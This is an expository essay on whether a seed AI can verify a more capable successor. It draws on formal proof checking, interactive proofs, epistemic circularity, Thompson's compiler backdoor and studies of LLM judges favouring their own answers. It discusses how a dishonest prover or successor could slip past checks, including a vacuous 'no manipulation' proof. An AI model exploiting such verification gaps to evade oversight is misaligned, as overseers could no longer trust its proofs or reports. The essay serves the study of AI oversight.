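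On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out. This put mathematicians in roughly the position of a seed whose successor reasons better than it does.

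ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. Checking the proof was much quicker. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several independent checkers, and one, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

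Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions on 25 November, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000. The next day Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the 76,000-line version and found no errors. Cutting more than 99% of a proof by hand would probably break it somewhere, but a checker can confirm that the shorter proof still works.

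A checker can also go wrong. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to running one Lean project, warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project could spoil the verification. The people who checked Alpöge's proof dealt with this and several other risks, as ENTER.CO, HeadTopics and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describe:

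| What could go wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow. | They ran Lean's kernel and other programs on the proof. |
| A checker has a bug. | They used several checkers, written independently in different languages. |
| Code in the files interferes with the checker. | They exported the proof as inert data and checked that. |
| The proof assumes what it should prove. | They listed its axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones. |
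| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis. | They compared the statement with the definition in Mathlib. |

Mint adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a checker accepts every proof in Lean's logic, and that logic is consistent, the logic cannot prove that the checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. The guarantee therefore needs a further assumption or must cover less than the whole logic. Mathematicians can accept this limit, and so can a seed, but the seed's builders have to supply the assumption.

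### Why the statement caused so little trouble

Hindustan Times points out that Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim written in the file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. People had to judge that. They could do so because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. In ordinary notation, it is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

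The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis needs the condition s ≠ 1 because functions in Lean must return a value for every input, even though the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib therefore gives ζ(1) an arbitrary "junk" value. If that value were 0, then without the condition the number 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on a project to formalise the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, which included a formal statement of the hypothesis.

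Sutherland also tested the statement by checking whether the proof led to other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This would probably have exposed a wrong definition. Nobody could run this test on "the successor is better at philosophy", because that claim has no agreed equivalents.

According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought the proof was exceedingly likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein has since been writing an account of its ideas, with help from several AI models. Knowing that a theorem is true is enough for many purposes in mathematics, but in philosophy people often want the reasons as much as the answer.

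### A checker that approves its own replacements

The kernel has stayed the same so far, but a self-improving system will also have reason to replace its checker. The Milawa theorem prover, which Jared Davis developed for his 2009 doctorate, shows how it can do this safely.

Davis's project page, *Milawa*, describes a series of checkers called A, B, C, D and so on. A is short enough for people to verify by reading it. Each later checker is more powerful than the one before, and each needs the previous checker's approval. To approve B, A has to accept a proof of this statement:

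For every p and every formula F, if B accepts p as a proof of F, then there is a proof of F that A would accept.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the statement is only that a proof of F exists, not that F is true. Payor's Bot* uses the same idea when it accepts a successor. To prove the statement, one shows how to expand each of B's shortcuts into steps that A allows.

Suppose A can rearrange a sum only by swapping two neighbouring terms. Reversing a sum of 1,000 different terms then takes 499,500 steps. B could instead have a rule that two sums are equal if they contain the same terms, which it can check by sorting them. Someone has to prove in A, once, that swaps can always turn one such sum into the other. After that, B can reverse the sum in one step.

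Davis used the final and most powerful prover in the series to find the soundness proofs for B, C and the rest, and had it write them out for the lower checkers to verify. A seed may likewise be unable to prove that its successor is sound, but it could run the successor in isolation, ask for the proof, and check it. Finding the proof may take the successor's insight, but the seed's task isn't circular, because the seed checks the proof itself. Running an unapproved successor is risky, as is using tools that it has touched. The seed must also write the statement to be proved, or at least recognise the right one.

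Each checker in the series accepts only formulas that A could have accepted, given a long enough proof. If A's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, none of its replacements will ever prove Goodstein's theorem. But a seed that never adopted another axiom could still learn a great deal from a successor that is good at finding proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, uses only standard axioms, yet mathematicians went without it for 167 years.

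In the slides for *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) lists three conditions for trusting a computer-checked proof: we have to guard against mistakes by the computer, be confident in the logic, and believe that the program accepts only theorems. The series of checkers deals with the last condition, provided A is right.

Later work reduced what one has to trust about A. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about the machine code that runs the Lisp to prove that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on this verified Lisp. In a longer version of the paper, Davis and Myreen (2015) wrote that they believed this was the most comprehensive evidence yet of a theorem prover's soundness.

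Milawa verified its own extensions, but verifying Milawa itself required a stronger system, HOL4, which uses higher-order logic. The system had to be stronger because a proof that Milawa's logic is sound also shows that it is consistent.

### From "provable" to "true"

An agent that acts on what its successor proves must be able to infer F from "F is provable". Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built this step into HOL4 in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, a set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove one exists. This let them construct, inside higher-order logic, a model in which all the axioms of higher-order logic hold. Any provable F is true in the model, and they showed how to ensure that F means the same thing inside the model and outside it. By assuming an infinite sequence of such cardinals, they could also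 implement a technique related to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism.

The Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked anonymous reviewers to assess the paper. Soares (2016) reproduces their comments with replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. An external reviewer noted that the authors had not tried the method on any self-updating program and seemed to lack a working program inside HOL4 for checking the successor's proofs, which they would need for such a test. The reviewer thought the approach might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. Soares agreed and added that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

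One of the funder's advisers doubted that the problem matters for practical AI, expecting that systems would not face it if they reasoned with probabilities and judged their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. But when another adviser argued that real agents will rely on rules of thumb, Soares replied that if those rules approximate something that cannot work, they probably won't work well either. That is a reason to study the problem, but it isn't evidence that this particular solution would be of much use to a seed.

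An adviser also asked why agents couldn't just add reflection axioms up to some finite depth. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but said that MIRI had no plan to build such agents and was trying to learn what its models of reasoning lacked. The finite version might be enough for a seed whose only goal is a better successor. Either way, somebody has to accept new axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar needed large cardinals, and whether to believe in them is partly a philosophical question.

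### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin applies the kernel design directly to systems that rewrite themselves. The proposal has three components: the system to be changed, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that admits a change only if it comes with the required evidence. The proposer can be a language model and doesn't have to be trustworthy. The gate applies a policy, a condition that every change has to meet.

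In the main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the proposed changes alter how it applies functions. The gate is Lean's kernel. The policy requires a conservative extension, which roughly means anything the interpreter could already calculate must keep its old value. In the interpreter's notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2, so (2 3 4) would normally be an error because 2 isn't a function.

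| Proposed change | (2 3 4) | (+ 1 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a number in first position as "multiply by this number" | was an error, now 24 | still 3 | The gate admits it. |
| Double every numerical result | still an error | would become 6 | The gate refuses it, because no valid proof exists. |

The interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of admitted changes. The policy can also change, but only if the change passes another gate one level up, which has its own policy. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can never work together, and what the logic of such towers is.

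Like every check that demands proof, the gate will reject some real improvements. Its policy of accepting only conservative extensions creates a more specific problem for philosophy, because a conservative extension can answer previously unanswered questions but can never change an answer. If a causal seed applied this policy to its own advice, and it already advised taking both boxes after an early scan, every later version would have to give the same advice. A looser policy could allow corrections, but it would have to state which changes count as corrections, so the seed would again have to specify good philosophy.

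### Questioning a stronger prover

A written proof can be too long for a weak checker to read. Computer scientists showed in the 1980s and 1990s that a checker can sometimes ask a powerful prover a few random questions instead of reading the proof, a procedure called an interactive proof.

Take the formula "(x or y) and (not-y or z)", where each letter is true or false. There are eight ways to fill in the letters, and the prover claims that exactly four of them make the formula true. With three letters, the verifier could try all eight. But 100 letters have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the verifier needs a different method. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found one, now known as the sum-check protocol.

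The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial, writing 1 for true and 0 for false:

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

This equals 1 when the letters make the formula true and 0 when they don't, so the prover claims that the eight values add up to 4. The verifier can also put in numbers that aren't truth values, such as x = 5, which help it catch lies. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101.

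In each round, the prover leaves one letter open, sums g over both values of every later letter, and sends the resulting polynomial. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then picks a random number for the open letter. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim.

| Round | The prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random choice | Next claim |
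|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | x = 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4y² − 13y + 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | y = 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 − 21z | 14 − 7 = 7 | z = 2 | −28 |

Finally, the verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) for itself. It gets (5 + 3 − 15) × (1 − 3 + 6) = −7 × 4 = −28, which matches, so it accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had falsely claimed that the count was 5. The correct polynomial, 2x + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at x = 0, so unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover has to defend 16 when the true value is 11. In the last step the verifier calculates the true value and sees that the prover's claim is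 false.

A false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than one point in the first round, two in the second, where the polynomial has a squared term, and one in the third. The chance that a false claim passes the check is therefore at most 4/101, or about 4%. Using a prime near 2 × 10¹⁸ instead of 101 lowers this limit to about 2 in 10¹⁸. A billion checks would then carry a total risk of at most about 2 in a billion, which is small enough to meet the requirement set by the argument about compounding risks.

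With 100 letters, the verifier needs 100 rounds and one calculation of g, while the prover may need to do an astronomical amount of work. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an unreasonable amount of time. These problems include working out who wins many board games under perfect play.

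The verifier can check a prover that is dishonest and has unlimited intelligence, provided that the verifier does its own arithmetic correctly, limits the degree of the polynomials it accepts, and chooses numbers that the prover cannot predict. If the prover knew that the verifier would choose x = 5, it could send a false polynomial that has the correct value at 5. The result is also probabilistic, so a seed that insists on a proof in T would have to relax its rule slightly.

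Like Milawa's later checkers, these protocols make checking faster but add no new theorems. The count of 4 is the result of a finite calculation, so Peano arithmetic could already prove it.

Engineers now use provers and verifiers to check AI systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves cryptographically that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as ordinary use, but a verifier could check a proof for about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in 17 seconds on ordinary processors. The developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe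 the same protocol.

A seed could use such a tool to confirm that an answer came from the successor it approved, but this would not show that the answer was right. The sum-check protocol also depends on the fact that a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a random test will probably expose it. An argument about insects could have only one false premise, which a random test might miss.

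### How well do AI systems formalise what people mean?

All of these methods start from a formal statement. If AI systems could reliably translate informal claims into formal ones, a seed might leave the translation to its successor as well.

AI systems have become very productive at writing formal proofs in mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a startup's AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered a model to a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a Paul Erdős conjecture. The model wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks.

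Such feats are good evidence that AI systems can formalise difficult proofs, but weaker evidence that they formalise statements correctly. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it can't check whether a definition means what it was intended to mean. A large library tests definitions indirectly, because a wrong definition will often make some theorem that depends on it impossible to prove. An isolated claim has no later theorems to test it. These figures also measure how much the systems produced, which is little evidence of how often a formal statement differs from what the original author meant.

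On 29 November Axiom Math, the same startup, announced that it had extended the method used in the Riemann proof to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found that the code compiles and relies on exactly three outside axioms, as the company had disclosed. Each axiom stands for a published theorem. The remaining uncertainty is whether the axioms match those theorems. Somebody still had to compare them, because if an axiom is even slightly stronger than its theorem, the whole result may rest on a falsehood.

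Software has the same problem. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced an effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in the system and explains that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it. A reader of the announcement might easily have assumed that the verification covered more.

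Suppose a seed asks its successor to formalise and prove "I never manipulate anyone". The successor defines manipulation as causing a belief that the person would give up after reflecting on it. But its formal model of a person mistakenly implies that reflection never changes anyone's beliefs. Nothing then counts as manipulation, so the theorem is easy to prove. Lean would accept this proof even for a successor that brainwashes people.

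The seed's one good defence is to try to prove the same theorem about a system it knows to be manipulative. If the proof succeeds, the definition is wrong. This test would catch the mistake about reflection, and it takes little philosophical skill. But it only checks the definition against cases the seed already recognises as manipulation. It would miss the flaw in a definition that covers lies and threats but leaves out some subtler method of persuasion the seed has never thought about.

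A checker can also help with philosophical arguments by listing what they assume. Suppose the successor argues for a thousand pages that insects matter morally, and Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from three premises: anything that can suffer matters morally, anything that behaves in a certain way can suffer, and insects behave in that way. The seed no longer has to follow the thousand pages. It can test the premise about insect behaviour by watching insects. The two premises about suffering are philosophical claims, which the seed must judge with the abilities it already has.

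## Can an improved system vouch for its own improvement?

A seed that has to judge philosophical premises, such as the two about suffering, may be tempted to leave that to the successor, which should be the better philosopher. The successor could offer a proof, a verdict or a revised standard, and each asks for a different kind of trust:

| What the successor offers | Example | What the seed has to trust |
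|---|---|---|
| A proof | A derivation, in the seed's own theory, that the successor finds every proof the seed would find | Its own axioms and its own proof checker |
| A verdict | "I have thought about it for a long time, and insects matter morally" | The successor's judgement |
| A revised standard | "Good philosophers give less weight to simple theories than you do, and by that measure I am better" | Whatever it uses to judge the new standard |

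Only the proof requires no trust in the successor, because a confused or dishonest system cannot make an invalid step valid. But a proof covers only what the seed can state and derive from axioms it already accepts, which leaves out most of philosophy.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

The successor might instead reason in its own theory S, which adds new axioms to Peano arithmetic (PA), and offer a proof in S that S is consistent. The seed can confirm that every step follows the rules of S. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so this proof would exist even if S were inconsistent.

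Because S contains PA, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if S proves its own consistency, stated in the usual way, then S is inconsistent. The seed should therefore reject S if it sees a valid proof of this kind. The seed learns very little from not seeing one, because S could still be inconsistent in ways nobody has found yet.

Some weaker theories can prove their own consistency without being inconsistent. The computer scientist Dan Willard was the first to study them systematically. The proof is very short because the theory has an axiom that amounts to "no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, so the axiom is not evidence that a theory is consistent. We know that Willard's theories are consistent because he proved it from outside them, using ordinary mathematics.

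These theories neither assume nor prove that every pair of numbers has a product, though they can still prove particular facts such as 3 × 4 = 12. This matters because multiplication lets you square numbers, and repeated squaring makes them grow much faster than repeated doubling. If you start with 2, doubling it 50 times gives a number with 52 binary digits, while squaring it 50 times gives one with about 10¹⁵. Gödel's argument needs a theory that can handle the very large numbers that code proofs about proofs. Willard's paper *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) explains that two of his constructions fail if one adds the assumption that every pair of numbers has a product.

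The result can also depend on what counts as a proof. Willard describes a set of axioms with an extension that proves its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs. No consistent extension of the same axioms can do so for semantic tableaux, another style of proof. Any contradiction provable in one style is provable in the other, but translating the proof can make it exponentially longer, and theories this weak cannot show that such long proofs exist.

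A successor limited to one of these theories would be much weaker at mathematics than a seed that uses PA. The seed would also learn nothing from the successor's statement that its theory is consistent, because that statement would be an axiom even if the theory were inconsistent.

### Checking a gauge by reading it

Epistemologists have studied the same problem for beliefs in general. In Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example, Roxanne drives a car with an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it is accurate. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, so it was right. After ten days of this, she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten and infers that the gauge is reliable.

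Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think something is wrong with it. Roxanne would get ten matches out of ten even if the gauge were broken, because she compares each reading with a belief that she took from that reading. She should have used a dipstick, which Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* mentions. Suppose an accurate gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one that points at random agrees 20% of the time. Ten matches out of ten would then be about 5.8 million times more likely with an accurate gauge than with a broken one.

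Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes bootstrapping from a more direct method that he calls self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He meets a stranger and asks, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes it.

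A knight and a knave would both say yes. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, he should now think there is a 40% chance that the stranger is a knight, 40% that he is a knave and 20% that he is a fool. The answer is slight evidence that the stranger isn't a fool, but it doesn't help Raymond tell whether he is a knight or a knave. Likewise, a successor with excellent judgement and one that is confidently and systematically wrong would both tell the seed that they have excellent judgement.

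Raymond would do better to ask whether 2 + 2 = 4, which works on the island because a knave is wrong about everything. But a successor could be right about mathematics and wrong about ethics, so good answers to questions that the seed can check may be little evidence that its other answers are good.

Barnett argues that relying on a source about its own reliability is no worse than relying on it about anything else. Both are mistakes if you don't yet have reason to think the source reliable. On this view, a seed with no independent grounds for trusting its successor's philosophy should not believe the successor's verdict on insects either.

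Other philosophers think we may trust a source unless we have reason to doubt it. Barnett replies that this makes it hard to say where Roxanne goes wrong. If she may believe that the tank is full, she may also believe that the gauge was right today. If she may believe this on each of ten days, she may believe that the gauge made no mistakes in ten days, which is good inductive evidence that it is reliable. Anyone who accepts the first step but rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in between, and each of those steps looks reasonable.

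### Can anyone avoid the circle?

People seem to be in Roxanne's position with their own senses. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* discusses Stewart Cohen's version of the problem, which replaces the gauge with colour vision. Somebody shows you a series of cards, and the first looks red. You conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards, you conclude that your colour vision is reliable.

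According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston argued that any case for the reliability of perception, memory or reasoning will at some point use perception, memory or reasoning. He thought such a case could still succeed if perception is in fact reliable and a belief needs only a reliable source to be justified. A long record of correct perceptions could then justify the belief that perception is reliable. But Alston admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way for crystal balls. The argument therefore doesn't help us tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which the seed needs to do.

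Cohen objected that any theory of this kind makes knowledge too easy. The alternative is that a source can give you knowledge only if you know that the source is reliable. But if you must know this beforehand, you can never begin. You could establish that one source is reliable only by using another, whose reliability you would also have to establish, and your sources are finite. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve concludes that we should accept some circularity, because otherwise we know nothing. Alston argued on practical grounds for keeping our current ways of forming beliefs, because we cannot investigate anything without using some way of forming beliefs, and we have no non-circular case for switching to a different one.

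I think this reply is right about basic sources, but the successor is not one of the seed's basic sources, so the reply doesn't entitle the seed to accept the successor's word. The seed can use its own perception, memory and reasoning to examine the successor from outside, as Roxanne could use a dipstick. Circularity becomes unavoidable later, once the successor is in charge and has only its own judgement to rely on.

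A circular argument is also least useful to someone with a reason for doubt. If you learn that your colour vision may be faulty, looking at more cards won't restore your confidence, because you would be relying on the beliefs now in question. A seed that knows rewrites often go wrong has a similar reason to doubt any successor. Fumerton (2025), in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, asks why a legitimate method shouldn't be able to certify its own legitimacy. He argues that a satisfying answer is possible only if the certificate adds nothing to the assurance the method already provided.

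Self-examination can still reveal some faults. If a successor's philosophical answers were close to random, it would contradict itself when the seed asked the same question in different words. The seed could detect these contradictions without knowing the right answers, but it would not detect a consistent bias this way.

### Thompson's compiler

Computer security has a famous example of a flaw that survives every inspection a system makes of itself. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so an old version of the compiler has to translate the new one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, explained how someone could abuse this:

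1. Change the compiler so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. Compile the altered compiler once, then delete both changes from its source code.

Anyone who reads the source code will now find nothing wrong with it. If they recompile the compiler from this clean source, the old machine code puts both changes back.

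A seed could pass on a philosophical mistake in much the same way, although nobody would have planted it. Suppose a seed gives too much weight to simple theories. It will prefer drafts of its successor that share this bias, and the successor will do the same with drafts of its own successor, even if the specification never mentions simplicity.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack, which he called diverse double-compiling, and demonstrated it on real compilers, including the widely used GCC. It requires a second compiler from an unrelated source:

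1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result will differ from the suspect machine code, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect machine code, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler does not contain Thompson's changes and originally compiled itself from this source, the two will be identical, because two correct translations of one program give the same output for the same input. If it does contain the changes, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains the same changes. The second compiler can be slow and have many other faults, which is encouraging for a weak seed. However, a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, and the source code itself may be bad.

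To use this idea, the seed would need a second judge whose mistakes have different causes. Another successor built by the same seed would be a poor choice, because both successors could have inherited the seed's mistakes. So would any judge that the successor had trained or modified. The seed would also need a way to compare the judge's answers with the successor's. Wheeler could look for identical bits, but two philosophers may give different answers to the same question even when both are good, and their agreement wouldn't rule out that both are bad.

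A second judge helps most when its misses are independent of the first's. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad successors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of bad successors will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 10% will still get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5% will.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so models from different companies may not be independent enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for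 random choices.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although nobody has publicly described a link between them. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend with accuracy, but probably not all of it, since two good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

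*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity, and suggested that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to avoid it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a different kind of model designed for making judgements.

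Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when the grader had made the same ones. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when the grader's own answers were wrong. A seed AI that graded its successor this way would count every correction of its own views as an error.

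### Models as judges of their own work

A model might still be better at checking answers than at writing them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. One model answered each question, and the same model or another judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the gain from judging as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

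Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written. Even between families, a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was checking.

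Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. The newest models in the study already checked their work while answering, in 96% of answers for one family and 73% for another, so a second check had fewer errors left to find. But this doesn't explain why similarity between different models matters. In their review of self-improving systems, Zhang and colleagues add that models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse.

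The subject also mattered. Judges helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Philosophy is probably closer to questions of fact in this respect. You can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve one, but it is hard to see how you could recognise a good theory of evidence without already understanding evidence fairly well.

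Lu and colleagues tested only questions that have an agreed answer key. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing questions without one, using 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers.

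All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. So if the other judges put an answer in fourth place, its author would typically put it just above third. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
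| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is easy to misread. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. The Qwen models ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

The models favoured their own answers about as much (by 1.26 places) when they judged without a list of criteria. The effect fell by 0.09 places when Ansari and colleagues showed them which model had written each answer, so the judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or ways of reasoning, rather than to the names. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the models favoured their own work by 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know how often the model that wrote an answer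 was right about it and the other seven judges were wrong.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-preference is poor judgement. Earlier studies took questions that a model got wrong and counted how often it still preferred its own answer to a better one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the model's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the model was just as likely to prefer that answer, it was not favouring itself.

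This explained 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier studies. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance of being the better ones, about 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. But a real preference remained in some cases, such as 20 points for Qwen2.5 72B on the same problems, although that figure comes from only 20 questions.

The two studies are compatible. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models and asked whether a judge favours its own *bad* answers, while Ansari and colleagues asked whether it favours its own answers, good or bad. The explanation matters to a seed mainly because it affects the remedy. If the successor favours its own work, an outside judge of the same ability would help. If the successor can't tell good answers from bad ones, the seed needs a better judge, which is what the successor was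 supposed to be.

Other experiments have looked for the cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of constraints for stories, which carry no writing style. The models showed no preference for their own sets when they did not know who had chosen them. But labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that those built on Qwen tended to favour one another. A successor built on the seed's own model could be subject to all of these effects.

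### When the successor changes the standard

These experiments hold the question fixed and compare the judges. A successor that is better at philosophy may also change its mind about what makes an answer good. Suppose it reports that it scores 95 on a test of philosophical judgement, whereas the seed scored only 80. The full results might look like this:

| | Seed's test | Successor's test |
|---|---|---|
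| Seed | 80 | 60 |
| Successor | 70 | 95 |

Each system is better by its own test. The report was true but compared scores from different tests.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that this is a general problem for any system that can edit its own evaluators. Perrier represents an update (U), the tests the system uses to tell its features apart (D), and the system's description of itself (R) as operations on the system's state. UR means describing the system and then applying the update to the description, while RU means updating the system and then describing the result. If these always agree, the old description carries over reliably to the new system. Mathematicians write their difference, UR − RU, as [U, R].

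Perrier proves that if the description is made from the tests, together with parts that the update leaves alone, then

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + ...,

where the A's and B's depend on how the description uses the tests. If the update doesn't affect the tests, [U, D] is zero and so is the whole sum. If it does affect them, the sum is generally not zero, and the new description won't match what one would get by updating the old one. Whether the system has stayed the same in the ways that matter then depends on which standard an observer decides to hold fixed. Perrier notes that the Gödel machine avoids this by keeping its background for proofs fixed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine by keeping its benchmarks fixed.

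The algebra is correct, but it follows in a few lines from the product rule, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The terms in the sum can cancel. Perrier treats this as exceptional, but a designer who wanted some property to survive every update might arrange it on purpose. The argument shows that a system which has replaced its tests can't use the new ones to determine whether they are worse than the old ones, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

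The seed could also require the successor to do better on the old test, which in the table means scoring more than 80 in the first column. This requirement is sensible for most changes, but it rejects any successor whose main improvement is to correct the old test, as would a rule that admits only conservative extensions.

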